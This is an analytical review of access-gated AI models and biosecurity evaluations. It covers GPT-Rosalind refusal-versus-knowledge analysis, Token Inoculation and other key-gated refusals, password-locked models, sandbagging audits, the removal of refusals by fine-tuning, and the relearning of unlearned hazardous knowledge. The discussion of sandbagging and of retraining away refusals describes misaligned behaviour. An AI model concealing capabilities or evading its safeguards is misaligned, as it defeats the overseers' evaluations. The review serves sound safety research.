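| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% | +1.2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |

OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but by its own figures the model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and on a DNA-design test (13.64% against 13.82%). The ProtocolQA gap is about one question out of 108, which is too small to matter much. The gain on TroubleshootingBench is equivalent to about 14 of its 156 questions.

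OpenAI says that it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. The virology score fits that statement, but the TroubleshootingBench score makes it less reassuring. Scientists from several fields, including virology and microbiology, wrote TroubleshootingBench from protocols they had used themselves, and OpenAI counts it among its risk tests because it measures tacit knowledge. Training on ordinary laboratory work could therefore make a model more useful to someone with a harmful project, even if the material contained nothing about weapons.

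The card also has scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer. It reached 49.6% on TroubleshootingBench, so the extra training helped more on this test than the extra computation did. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology and biorisk knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, classes the new model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the same level as GPT-5.5 and below "Critical". It has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reused GPT-5.5's rating for the ability to improve AI systems without a new assessment, because the added biology data had nothing to do with AI research. That is a reasonable judgement, but it rests on an assumption about what the training could have affected.

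### Separating willingness from knowledge and skill

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and also trained it on more biology. A higher score could therefore reflect fewer refusals, new knowledge, or greater skill in using what the model already knew, so the gap between the two models can't be read as a measure of how much refusals had lowered GPT-5.5's score.

A rough calculation shows how much of the 9.2-point gain on TroubleshootingBench could come from ending refusals. If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong, and a model refuses a share *r* of the questions but would have got a share *b* of those right, ending the refusals adds *r* × *b* to its score without any learning. If GPT-5.5 would have got 53% of its refused questions right, refusing about 17% of the test would be enough to account for the whole gain. If those questions were harder and *b* were 40%, it would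 have had to refuse 23%.

Neither refusal rate is implausible. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra imply that the model refused about 15% of the questions on what appears to be the same test, while GPT-5.5 refused almost none of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens. OpenAI doesn't state in the Rosalind card how often GPT-5.5 refused, how those refusals were scored, or whether the test used the released GPT-5.5 or a helpful-only variant. If OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, as it does when it calculates upper bounds, fewer refusals would lower the new model's score instead of raising it, and might explain its fall in virology.

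Some of the gains probably reflect greater skill in biology. GPT-5.5 had little reason to refuse questions about medicinal chemistry or genomics, yet GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did slightly better on both. It also used 31% fewer tokens on the genomics tasks and 5% fewer on Labwork Bench. Refusals tend to be short, so if GPT-5.5 had been refusing many of these tasks, it would probably have used fewer tokens than its successor. This evidence is indirect, and a reasoning model can deliberate at length before it refuses. I would read the table differently if the largest gains had been in the most sensitive fields, where GPT-5.5 had most reason to refuse, but the score fell in virology, the most obviously sensitive subject on the list.

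Four versions of the model would separate the effects. The scores below are invented, apart from the first and last, which are rounded from TroubleshootingBench. Both scenarios are consistent with those two published results:

| Version | Refuses sophisticated biology? | Extra life-science training? | If refusals explain most of the gain | If training explains most of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | 44% | 44% |
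| Permissive training only | No | No | 51% | 45% |
| Life-science training only | Yes | Yes | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | No | Yes | 53% | 53% |

The second row matters most because comparing it with the first isolates the effect of willingness to answer, and comparing it with the last isolates the effect of the life-science training, provided that every version gets the same questions, tools and token budget. A helpful-only GPT-5.5 could fill that row, though how OpenAI made it would affect the result. Evaluators could then give both permissive versions the relevant reference material. If that closed the gap between them, the specialist's advantage was probably knowledge; otherwise, the specialist was probably better at reasoning about the material.

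OpenAI has built something close to the second row in cybersecurity. It trained the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and the full June version to be more capable too. Running GPT-5.5, the preview and the full version on ExploitGym would show how much of the 13.6-point gain came from each step. In its June announcement, OpenAI compared only the full version with GPT-5.5 and didn't specify which safeguards GPT-5.5 had during the tests.

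The tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 would suit such a comparison too. The October addendum keeps four of the earlier risk tests and replaces the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four new ones. Three of the new tests, on the function of a human protein, coronavirus cell entry and the evolution of bacterial viruses, appear to match tests that OpenAI ran on both the refusal-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra. Comparing a specialist model's scores with those of both versions of its base model would help considerably to separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

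### What the gate protects

OpenAI argues for giving vetted users more capability because defenders need it before attackers get it. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) says that people working to prevent and detect biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats, and that this requires controlled access. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that attackers will increasingly use AI regardless of what OpenAI does, so withholding the best tools from defenders has a downside. OpenAI can cite some results. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which together allowed an escape from one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

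On this view, the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Organisations that want GPT-Rosalind-5.5 must show that they do legitimate research, have proper oversight and can control who uses the model. OpenAI monitors use and can revoke access. Information about who is asking can allow better decisions than a filter can make from the text of a request alone.

The objection is that extra training makes a failure of the access restrictions more dangerous. Someone who steals a specialist model gets the public model's underlying capability plus whatever the extra training added, and has fewer learned refusals to overcome. The same is true of a vetted employee with bad intentions or an attacker who takes over an approved account. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 depends particularly on vetting because OpenAI chose not to block unsafe answers automatically in real time. Its monitoring can lead to a ban,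 but the user may already have the answer by then. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment.

OpenAI has expanded access to its restricted versions. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the series left its research preview in September and became available to eligible organisations worldwide. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added a plan for university laboratories. According to OpenAI's account of its partner programme, approved security companies can also use Daybreak Blue or Red in the products and services they sell. OpenAI's vetting has to work for all of these users, although most will be people it wants to help.

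This objection matters more when the extra training adds more capability, but so far the measured gains look modest compared with the progress of general models. GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed below OpenAI's Critical threshold in August. Less than a month later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had crossed that threshold and released it to the public with safeguards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4%, slightly above the 39.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. However, OpenAI changed its version of the test between the two results. A thief would probably have gained more hacking ability from the general model's weights than from those of the older specialist model. The objection is stronger for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI presents as a major advance in security research when its general models are already at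 the Critical level.

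## Models trained to answer only when a secret token is present

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot retrain GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without one part of its training to see what that part did, but they can run such experiments on smaller models with public weights. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe Token Inoculation, a restriction they developed at the AI laboratory of the South Korean company Naver. It trains a model to refuse hazardous biology questions unless a special token comes just before the answer. They state that the method adds no hazardous knowledge, and they publish enough detail for others to examine that claim.

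### From inoculation prompts to a token

Token Inoculation grew out of inoculation prompting, a way to stop a model from picking up an unwanted habit during fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches a model both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish unsurprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to adopt Spanish in general.

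The instruction has to mean something to the model. In their tests on misaligned behaviour, a meaningless string did not have this effect, but prompts that relied on an invented association did once earlier training had taught the model that association. A companion paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out a behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains after training.

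Lee and colleagues first give a meaning to a token that is new to the model. They also use the effect to restrict access. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts still brought out the behaviour they had suppressed, which is a problem if the aim is to remove it. Under an access restriction, the ability should come back, but only in response to the right signal.

### How the training works

The method starts from a model that has already had ordinary post-training. The researchers first choose which sentences to count as hazardous, taking them from a collection of biology papers that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. The collection is called the "forget corpus" because unlearning researchers use it to specify what a model should lose. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the benchmark itself, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge.

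Two keyword lists pick out sentences about laboratory manipulation and sentences about clinical medicine. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. If *L* is the average vector of the laboratory sentences and *K* that of the clinical ones, the "hazard axis" is

*u* = (*L* − *K*) / ‖*L* − *K*‖,

and the hazard score of any sentence is the cosine of the angle between its vector and *u*. A score near 1 means that the sentence reads like laboratory work, and a negative score means that it reads more like clinical medicine. The researchers mark every sentence that scores above 0.15, which comes to 40.5% of the sentences in the corpus.

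This score measures wording and is only a loose measure of danger. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is a rough heuristic. In one passage reproduced in the paper, the marked sentence lists the immune cells that keep a common virus in check, while the sentences about patients before and after it are unmarked.

The second stage is continued pre-training, which means more next-token prediction on ordinary text. The model trains on 5,000 of the forget corpus's 24,453 documents, with the token before each marked sentence, and on 10,000 general documents. The researchers leave the token out of the training objective, so the model learns what tends to follow the token but not to write it.

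Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer questions when the token is present and refuse when it is absent. A language model generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the forget corpus, and each appears in the training data with the token and the letter of the right answer. Of these questions, 500 also appear without the token, followed by a refusal. Another 7,089 examples of general chat, common-sense questions and school science are meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

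Continued pre-training and fine-tuning both matter. When Lee and colleagues left out the marks during continued pre-training but kept the same fine-tuning, the model still got 36.9% of WMDP's biology questions right without the token, about twice as many as with the full method. Marking 86% of the sentences, however, lowered accuracy on ordinary virology questions.

In normal use the provider leaves the token out and the model refuses. For an authorised request, the provider's software could insert the token at the start of the model's answer, where a user's message can't reach. The protection therefore doesn't depend on keeping the token secret. When the researchers put the token in the user's question, the refusal rate on hazardous questions rose from 86.3% to 88.8%. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider holds the weights and controls the token, and that an attacker sees only the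 model's outputs and their probabilities. Their threat model excludes theft of the weights, and they say that an openly released model would need further defences.

### Performance without the token

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, and the MMLU figure averages biology, virology and non-scientific subjects from a widely used test of general knowledge:

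| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation, token absent | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, so a score of 17.9% reflects refusals, which count as wrong answers. Plain refusal training used the same refusals and general data without the hazardous answers. It suppressed performance in the hazardous domain further, but it also made the model refuse more harmless questions. That model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions in MMLU, compared with 33 for Token Inoculation.

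Token Inoculation did better than plain refusal training in these runs, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. On Lee and colleagues' combined score for safety and usefulness, which runs from 0 to 1, Token Inoculation scored 0.83. Plain refusal scored 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across only three runs, and 0.64 in a second comparison in the appendix. Token Inoculation also did less well on some other models. It kept 93% of Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU average but only about 78% of Llama 3.1-8B's, and Llama still scored 30.2% on WMDP-Bio.

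When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers, the model trained with Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and got 5.3% right. The RMU model refused almost none, answered 91.2% incorrectly and got 8.4% right. Wrong answers can still contain dangerous detail, so they had three language models check the answers for it. At least one of the three found actionable information in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers and 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's, compared with 45.0% of the original model's.

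Similar experiments with misaligned behaviour suggest that the behaviour can appear without the token. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token and used invented documents to teach it that unsafe behaviour belongs only where that token appears. They then trained the model on bad advice with the token present. Without the token, misalignment on broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but no such preparation. Prompts resembling those used in training raised the rate even without the token, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar weakness in inoculated models, which in one test gave misaligned answers 2% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with some evaluation prompts.

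Those studies concern behavior, and refusals to share biological knowledge may hold up better or worse. But a refusal rate measured with one prompt format is probably close to the best case for the developer. When Lee and colleagues further trained the version that writes its own answers to refuse jailbreak prompts, its accuracy without the token fell to 1.3%.

### Whether knowledge makes refusals more precise

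Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about the answers it must withhold. They tested this with a randomised experiment. Every run started from the same checkpoint, taken after continued pre-training. The researchers then varied how many of the 2,000 questions with the token had correct answers in the fine-tuning data, at five levels from 30% to 100%, with five runs at each level. Afterwards they measured each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio with the token supplied, and how selectively it refused without it:

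selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on MMLU ÷ refusal rate on WMDP-Bio).

A model that refuses 80% of the hazardous questions and 20% of the benign ones has a selectivity of 0.75. One that refuses both at the same rate has a selectivity of 0.

The researchers excluded one run because its refusal rates fell outside the limits they had set, leaving 24. Among these, the models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur less than 1% of the time.

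It is less clear that knowledge caused the difference. Lee and colleagues randomised the share of correct answers, but the correlation uses the accuracy they measured afterwards. In a second version, with 15 runs and answers of about 84 words, the correlation was 0.68 with measured accuracy and 0.52 with the randomised share. Training on wrong answers may also teach a model to answer wrongly after the token while the right answers remain in its weights. In that case, the low-accuracy models would give different answers but might have the same knowledge. The experiment is reasonable evidence that correct answers in the training data make refusals more selective, but weaker evidence about why.

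The experiment also shows that fine-tuning can affect the model's performance in the hazardous domain as well as gate access to it. Changing the answers to one set of questions changed the model's accuracy on another set. Wrong answers mainly lowered accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that correct answers raise it above where it started.

### Whether the training adds hazardous knowledge

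In their ethics statement, Lee and colleagues write that the method "neither introduces new hazardous knowledge nor increases a model's underlying capabilities". The best evidence comes from supplying the token, which opens the gate without changing the weights. They did this for three models, using a chat layout for both training and testing. Each cell gives the original model's score, then the trained model's score with the token:

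| Test | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 79.2% → 80.4% | 69.8% → 70.7% | 75.8% → 72.9% |
| MMLU biology | 89.6% → 84.9% | 77.3% → 73.9% | 85.5% → 82.9% |
| MMLU virology | 53.6% → 53.6% | 46.4% → 49.4% | 48.8% → 53.0% |
| MMLU non-scientific subjects | 79.4% → 89.1% | 66.2% → 80.7% | 70.2% → 86.8% |

WMDP-Bio scores rose slightly for two models and fell for the third. Qwen's gain is about 15 of 1,273 questions, small enough to be due to chance. After the extra training against jailbreaks, the version that writes its own answers got 43.6% of the hazardous questions right when given the token, compared with 42.7% for the original model.

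These results support the claim because WMDP-Bio should be good at detecting learning from this training. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), the biology forget corpus consists of papers that the benchmark's makers used to write its questions. If the model had learned much new biology from those papers, its score should have risen noticeably.

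However, the overlap may be weaker than that description implies. *SHRED* (2026) found that 92.9% of the correct answers in WMDP-Bio share at least one longer word with the forget corpus, but that many matches are coincidental and a substantial fraction of the benchmark's questions need knowledge from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also used only about a fifth of the corpus, or 5,000 documents. A model could have learned new facts from these documents that few test questions cover.

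The documents probably taught the model something. Continued pre-training uses the same objective that first taught the model biology, and that objective doesn't distinguish new facts from familiar ones. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that further training on documents can make a model believe new facts. They also write that a model "must be taught the responses it must refuse", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method adds no hazardous knowledge. They may mean that the model learns to produce answers it already had. That is plausible for models that had probably been trained on much of this literature, but the reported scores can't confirm it.

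Scores on non-scientific subjects, shown in the last row of the table, rose by 10 to 17 points, which biology papers can't explain. Qwen's gain was just as large without the token. The most likely explanation is answer format. Much of the general fine-tuning data consisted of multiple-choice questions, so the trained models may have become better at giving answers that the scoring software recognises. If so, the original models' scores throughout the table understate what they knew, and an unchanged WMDP-Bio score could hide a loss of knowledge offset by better formatting.

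The WMDP-Bio scores could also hide a gain in hazardous knowledge. MMLU biology scores fell by 3 to 5 points in all three models, even with the token supplied. If training damaged the models' general knowledge of biology, new hazardous knowledge could have offset that damage on WMDP-Bio. The virology scores, which held steady or rose, are also compatible with this explanation, although that test has only 166 questions. Several effects may have cancelled out, and comparing one score before training with one after can't separate them.

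Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow measure of capability. A model may recognise the right option without being able to plan an experiment or diagnose a failed one, and training could improve those skills without affecting the score. Fine-tuning in the main version of Token Inoculation is relatively unlikely to teach those skills, since the target answers are single letters. The version with 84-word answers puts far more content into the training data, so results from the single-letter version may not apply to it.

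The token makes it possible to check refusal-corrected scores like SecureBio's, because it shows how the same weights do on the whole test. Without the token, Qwen refused 86.3% of WMDP-Bio and got 10.1% right, for a refusal-corrected score of 74%. With the token, it scored 80.4%. Llama's corrected score was 80%, compared with 70.7% with the token, and Phi-4's was 66%, compared with 72.9%. The corrected scores were off by 7 to 10 points, too low for Qwen and Phi-4 and too high for Llama. Each comes from fewer than 300 answered questions, so part of the error is noise.

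### The missing controls and SudoLM

A few further comparisons would make the evidence on Token Inoculation much stronger:

- **The same domain data without a gate.** This model would get the 5,000 documents and 2,000 answered questions, but no token and no refusals. Any difference between it and the gated model with the token supplied would be due to the gate.
- **General data only.** A model trained on just the chat, common-sense and school-science examples and the general documents would show how much of any change comes from format.
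- **Questions about papers the model didn't read.** The forget corpus has more than 19,000 documents that were not in the sample. If accuracy rose more on questions about the 5,000 training documents than on questions about the rest, the model learned from them.
- **Practical tasks with the token supplied.** Lee and colleagues measured actionable detail in answers without the token. The same measurement with the token, before and after training, would be more informative than another multiple-choice score.

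The first of these comparisons exists for an older method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, trained models to discuss medicine only when a key of ten random tokens appeared in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. The training data paired each medical question with a detailed answer and a refusal. The model learned to prefer the answer if the key was present and the refusal if it was not. The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on the medical data without a key, and had GPT-4 score the answers:

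| Model | Original | Plain medical fine-tuning | SudoLM with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 75.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 80.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 81.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |

With the key, Liu and colleagues' model scored 6 to 11 points higher than the original on medical questions. Fine-tuning without the gate produced most of that gain, so that part came from the medical data, not the gate. The gain may not reflect medical knowledge, because the training and test questions came from the same online forum and GPT-4 compared each answer with the forum doctor's reply. A model could score higher by learning to write like those doctors.

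Their second experiment avoids most of these problems because it used facts about fictitious authors, which could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. The researchers first taught Llama2-7B the facts, which raised its score for matching the reference answers from 0.281 to 0.947. They then trained it to answer only when given the key, and its score with the key was 0.933. The two larger models lost less than 0.01 at this step. Adding the gate therefore left the models' existing knowledge almost intact.

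The two experiments suggest that the content of the gate's training data matters more than the gate itself. The model should change little if the examples repeat what it has learned, but it can learn any new material they contain while it learns the gate. It is unclear where Token Inoculation falls between these cases, because nobody has measured how much of the material in its 5,000 documents the models already knew.

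### Other ways to tie knowledge to a credential

More recent designs differ in whether the credential opens existing knowledge or something the developer adds for authorised users. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) is close to the first kind. It rewrites every question in one of two subtly different vocabularies, depending on whether the user is authorised, and GPT-4o learns to answer one and refuse the other. The researchers used medicine and law as stand-ins for more dangerous subjects, which the model providers' terms ruled out. On a medical exam outside the training data, GPT-4o refused all of the unauthorised questions and answered 94.6% of the authorised ones. The test counted refusals, not correct answers, so it measured the gate's accuracy but not the model's medical ability. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) instead trains the model to compare, in its reasoning, the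 user's permissions with those the task requires before it answers.

Other systems add new abilities for authorised users during training. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses each training example twice, once with a key and the real answer, and once without the key and with a marker that blocks the response. The examples with the key also teach the task, so the model learns the task and the access restriction in the same training run. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a token to direct each request to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds the sensitive knowledge. The main model stays frozen while the adapter is trained, so users without the token get a model that never had that training.

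El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, object to keys placed in the prompt, including SudoLM's, citing earlier work in which a little fine-tuning restored the locked abilities of password-locked models without the password. Their own key rearranges about 5% of the model's weights. They trained the rearranged version on 400 invented biographies, and it recalled every one, while the public version recalled none. The two versions contain exactly the same numbers in a different order, yet their underlying capabilities differ, so having the same weights is a reliable sign of equal capability only if the weights are also in the same order.

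In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) take the view that refusal training and classifiers leave the underlying capability intact, which they consider a defect. During pre-training, their method stores most of what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity and two other fields in separate modules, which a provider can switch off for users who shouldn't have access. In an 800-million-parameter model, switching modules off worked about as well as never training on the data. As with unlearning, the method would have failed if switching off a module left the model's score in that field unchanged.

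## What returns when a restriction is trained away

Anyone who holds a model's weights, including a thief, a user of an openly released model or one of the developer's own testers, can train the model further. This can undo a learned refusal, and the model's performance afterwards is evidence of what it could do before. Suppose a restricted model scores close to zero on a biology test, and a short round of training that contains no biology brings it level with the original model. The training couldn't have supplied the biology, so the restricted model must already have had that knowledge.

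In practice, testers often train a model on material close to the test, so a higher score may reflect new knowledge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, which leaves testers no clear point at which to stop.

### Telling recovery from relearning

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, speak of elicitation when training makes a model more likely to do something already within its practical reach, and of creation when training extends that reach. They argue that a higher score doesn't reveal which of the two happened. Their argument rests on a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises drift from the starting model. If *p*₀(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* before training and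 *R*(*y*) is its reward, the ideal result of the training is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / *β*),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Take an invented model that refuses a question 999 times in 1,000 and answers it correctly once. If a correct answer earns one point more than a refusal and *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model then answers correctly about 96% of the time, although it could produce the answer from the start. If *p*₀ is effectively zero, however, the formula has nothing to multiply, and the answer has to come from somewhere else.

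A hidden ability and a missing one can look the same before training, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They therefore measure how much information a model absorbs during training. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples. These differences add up to the excess description length, in bits.

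Two hypothetical models start out guessing on four-option questions, an error of 2 bits per question, and training brings both down to 0.2 bits. One gets there after a single example, having absorbed only about 2 bits, so it probably had the ability already. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 900 bits.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, which leaves little room for new facts.

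A quick rise in score can still be misleading, because models learn the expected answer format early in training. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons should use the same algorithm.

Recovery is the better explanation if a handful of examples is enough, if the examples come from an unrelated subject, or if the model improves much faster than one that never had the knowledge. The last comparison is especially informative because it shows how much a model can learn from the same training, but it is expensive because the second model has to be trained from scratch.

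### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes the controlled test that most later work builds on. The researchers deliberately hid abilities in models so that they knew what there was to recover. In the coding experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems properly if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the model without the password and measured how close its score came to the score it had achieved with the password, which they treated as the ceiling.

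On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training clearly restored an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. On a fourth task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, the models improved quickly but stayed well below the ceiling.

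In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, training on demonstrations from one subject also restored performance on the other, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others. So if training on an unrelated task restores performance, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability, but a failure to restore it is only weak evidence that the model lacked it.

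The quality of the training signal mattered too. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a mediocre model stayed below the ceiling, however many demonstrations were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the performance on coding but worked poorly on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Li and Liu's formula gives the same result when *p*₀ is close to zero.

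Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why natural restrictions might be harder to undo than their locks. The locks followed a simple rule, and the researchers had just trained the models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have left the good behaviour easy to recover. They also didn't try to make the locks resist retraining. They did test whether it mattered that they had added the locks at the end, through fine-tuning. In a toy task with very small models, those locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as for those locked later.

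*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic that used password-locking to simulate sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and a second team tried to find the locked ones. The second team classified only one model correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could. Yet training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, while training against refusals or on other tasks did not.

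The second team did badly partly because the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had no lock. A higher score after training can therefore be ordinary improvement, so testers need an unrestricted model for comparison. Fine-tuning is still the standard tool. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found an alternative that did as well on eleven password-locked models, but ranks fine-tuning as the most reliable method that works on the weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach.

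### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Password locks are artificial, but OpenAI has run a similar test on a commercial model's real refusals. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained a near-final version before the release to see what a well-funded attacker could make it do.

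They began with the refusals alone. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals down to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held steady. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist training data, and separately in cybersecurity. The two fields came out very differently:

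| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the original model | Nearly total on one test about biological threats, uncommon on the others | None |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | A small gain on the hardest challenges, within the margin of error |
| Result against OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests, behind on the other three | Level or behind |

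On the biological threat test, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool. In cybersecurity, there were no refusals to remove and browsing rarely helped, so any gain had to come from the specialist training, which produced very little.

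This comparison supports the claim that refusals only gate a capability, because removing refusals made a much larger difference than intensive teaching did where there were no refusals to remove. However, Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist data and used simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have taught the model more. Also, steady GPQA scores show that removing the refusals did no broad damage, but not whether installing them had done any.

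### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place by design, whereas unlearning is supposed to remove it. If retraining quickly restores a capability, that supports a developer's claim that refusal training left it intact, but counts against a claim that unlearning erased it.

Models often recover from unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could stop a Llama 3 model from relearning WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge. The researchers trained on four-fifths of the questions and tested on the rest. This is a fair test of whether unlearning protects a released model, but it can't show that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the original model scored 51% and training could continue until the retrained one passed 60%. A model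 that passes 60% has learned something the original lacked, though that may only be how to take the test.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) has better evidence that knowledge survives unlearning. Training an unlearned model on material from either the biology or the cybersecurity part of WMDP brought back its knowledge of the other. Text about computer security can't teach virology, so the virology must still have been in the weights.

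Researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to make unlearning last. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that older methods take a shortcut. Training leaves the weights that produce the hazardous answers largely alone and turns other weights into suppressors, which later training easily disturbs. Their own method mostly prevents changes to weights that did not contribute to the hazardous answers, so that unlearning has to act on those that did. They then retrained each unlearned model on a fifth of the material it was meant to have forgotten. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, on which guessing would score about 25%:

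| Unlearning method | Biology before → after retraining | Cybersecurity before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training in reverse on the hazardous text) | 37.6% → 52.4% | 35.4% → 59.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% → 41.2% | 27.2% → 38.5% |
| SSIUU | 33.5% → 35.2% | 33.2% → 35.6% |
| CIR | 32.4% → 33.4% | 27.9% → 27.1% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 31.9% → 32.5% | 27.3% → 27.4% |

After retraining, models unlearned with gradient ascent or ELM regain between 9 and 24 points, those unlearned with SSIUU regain about two, and those unlearned with CIR or the new method regain almost none. CIR was published in 2025 and does almost as well as the new method, so most of the improvement came before the new method. The retraining used only a fifth of the material, and a model that regains little from that may regain more from all of it. The scores also can't show whether the knowledge is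 gone or only harder to reach.

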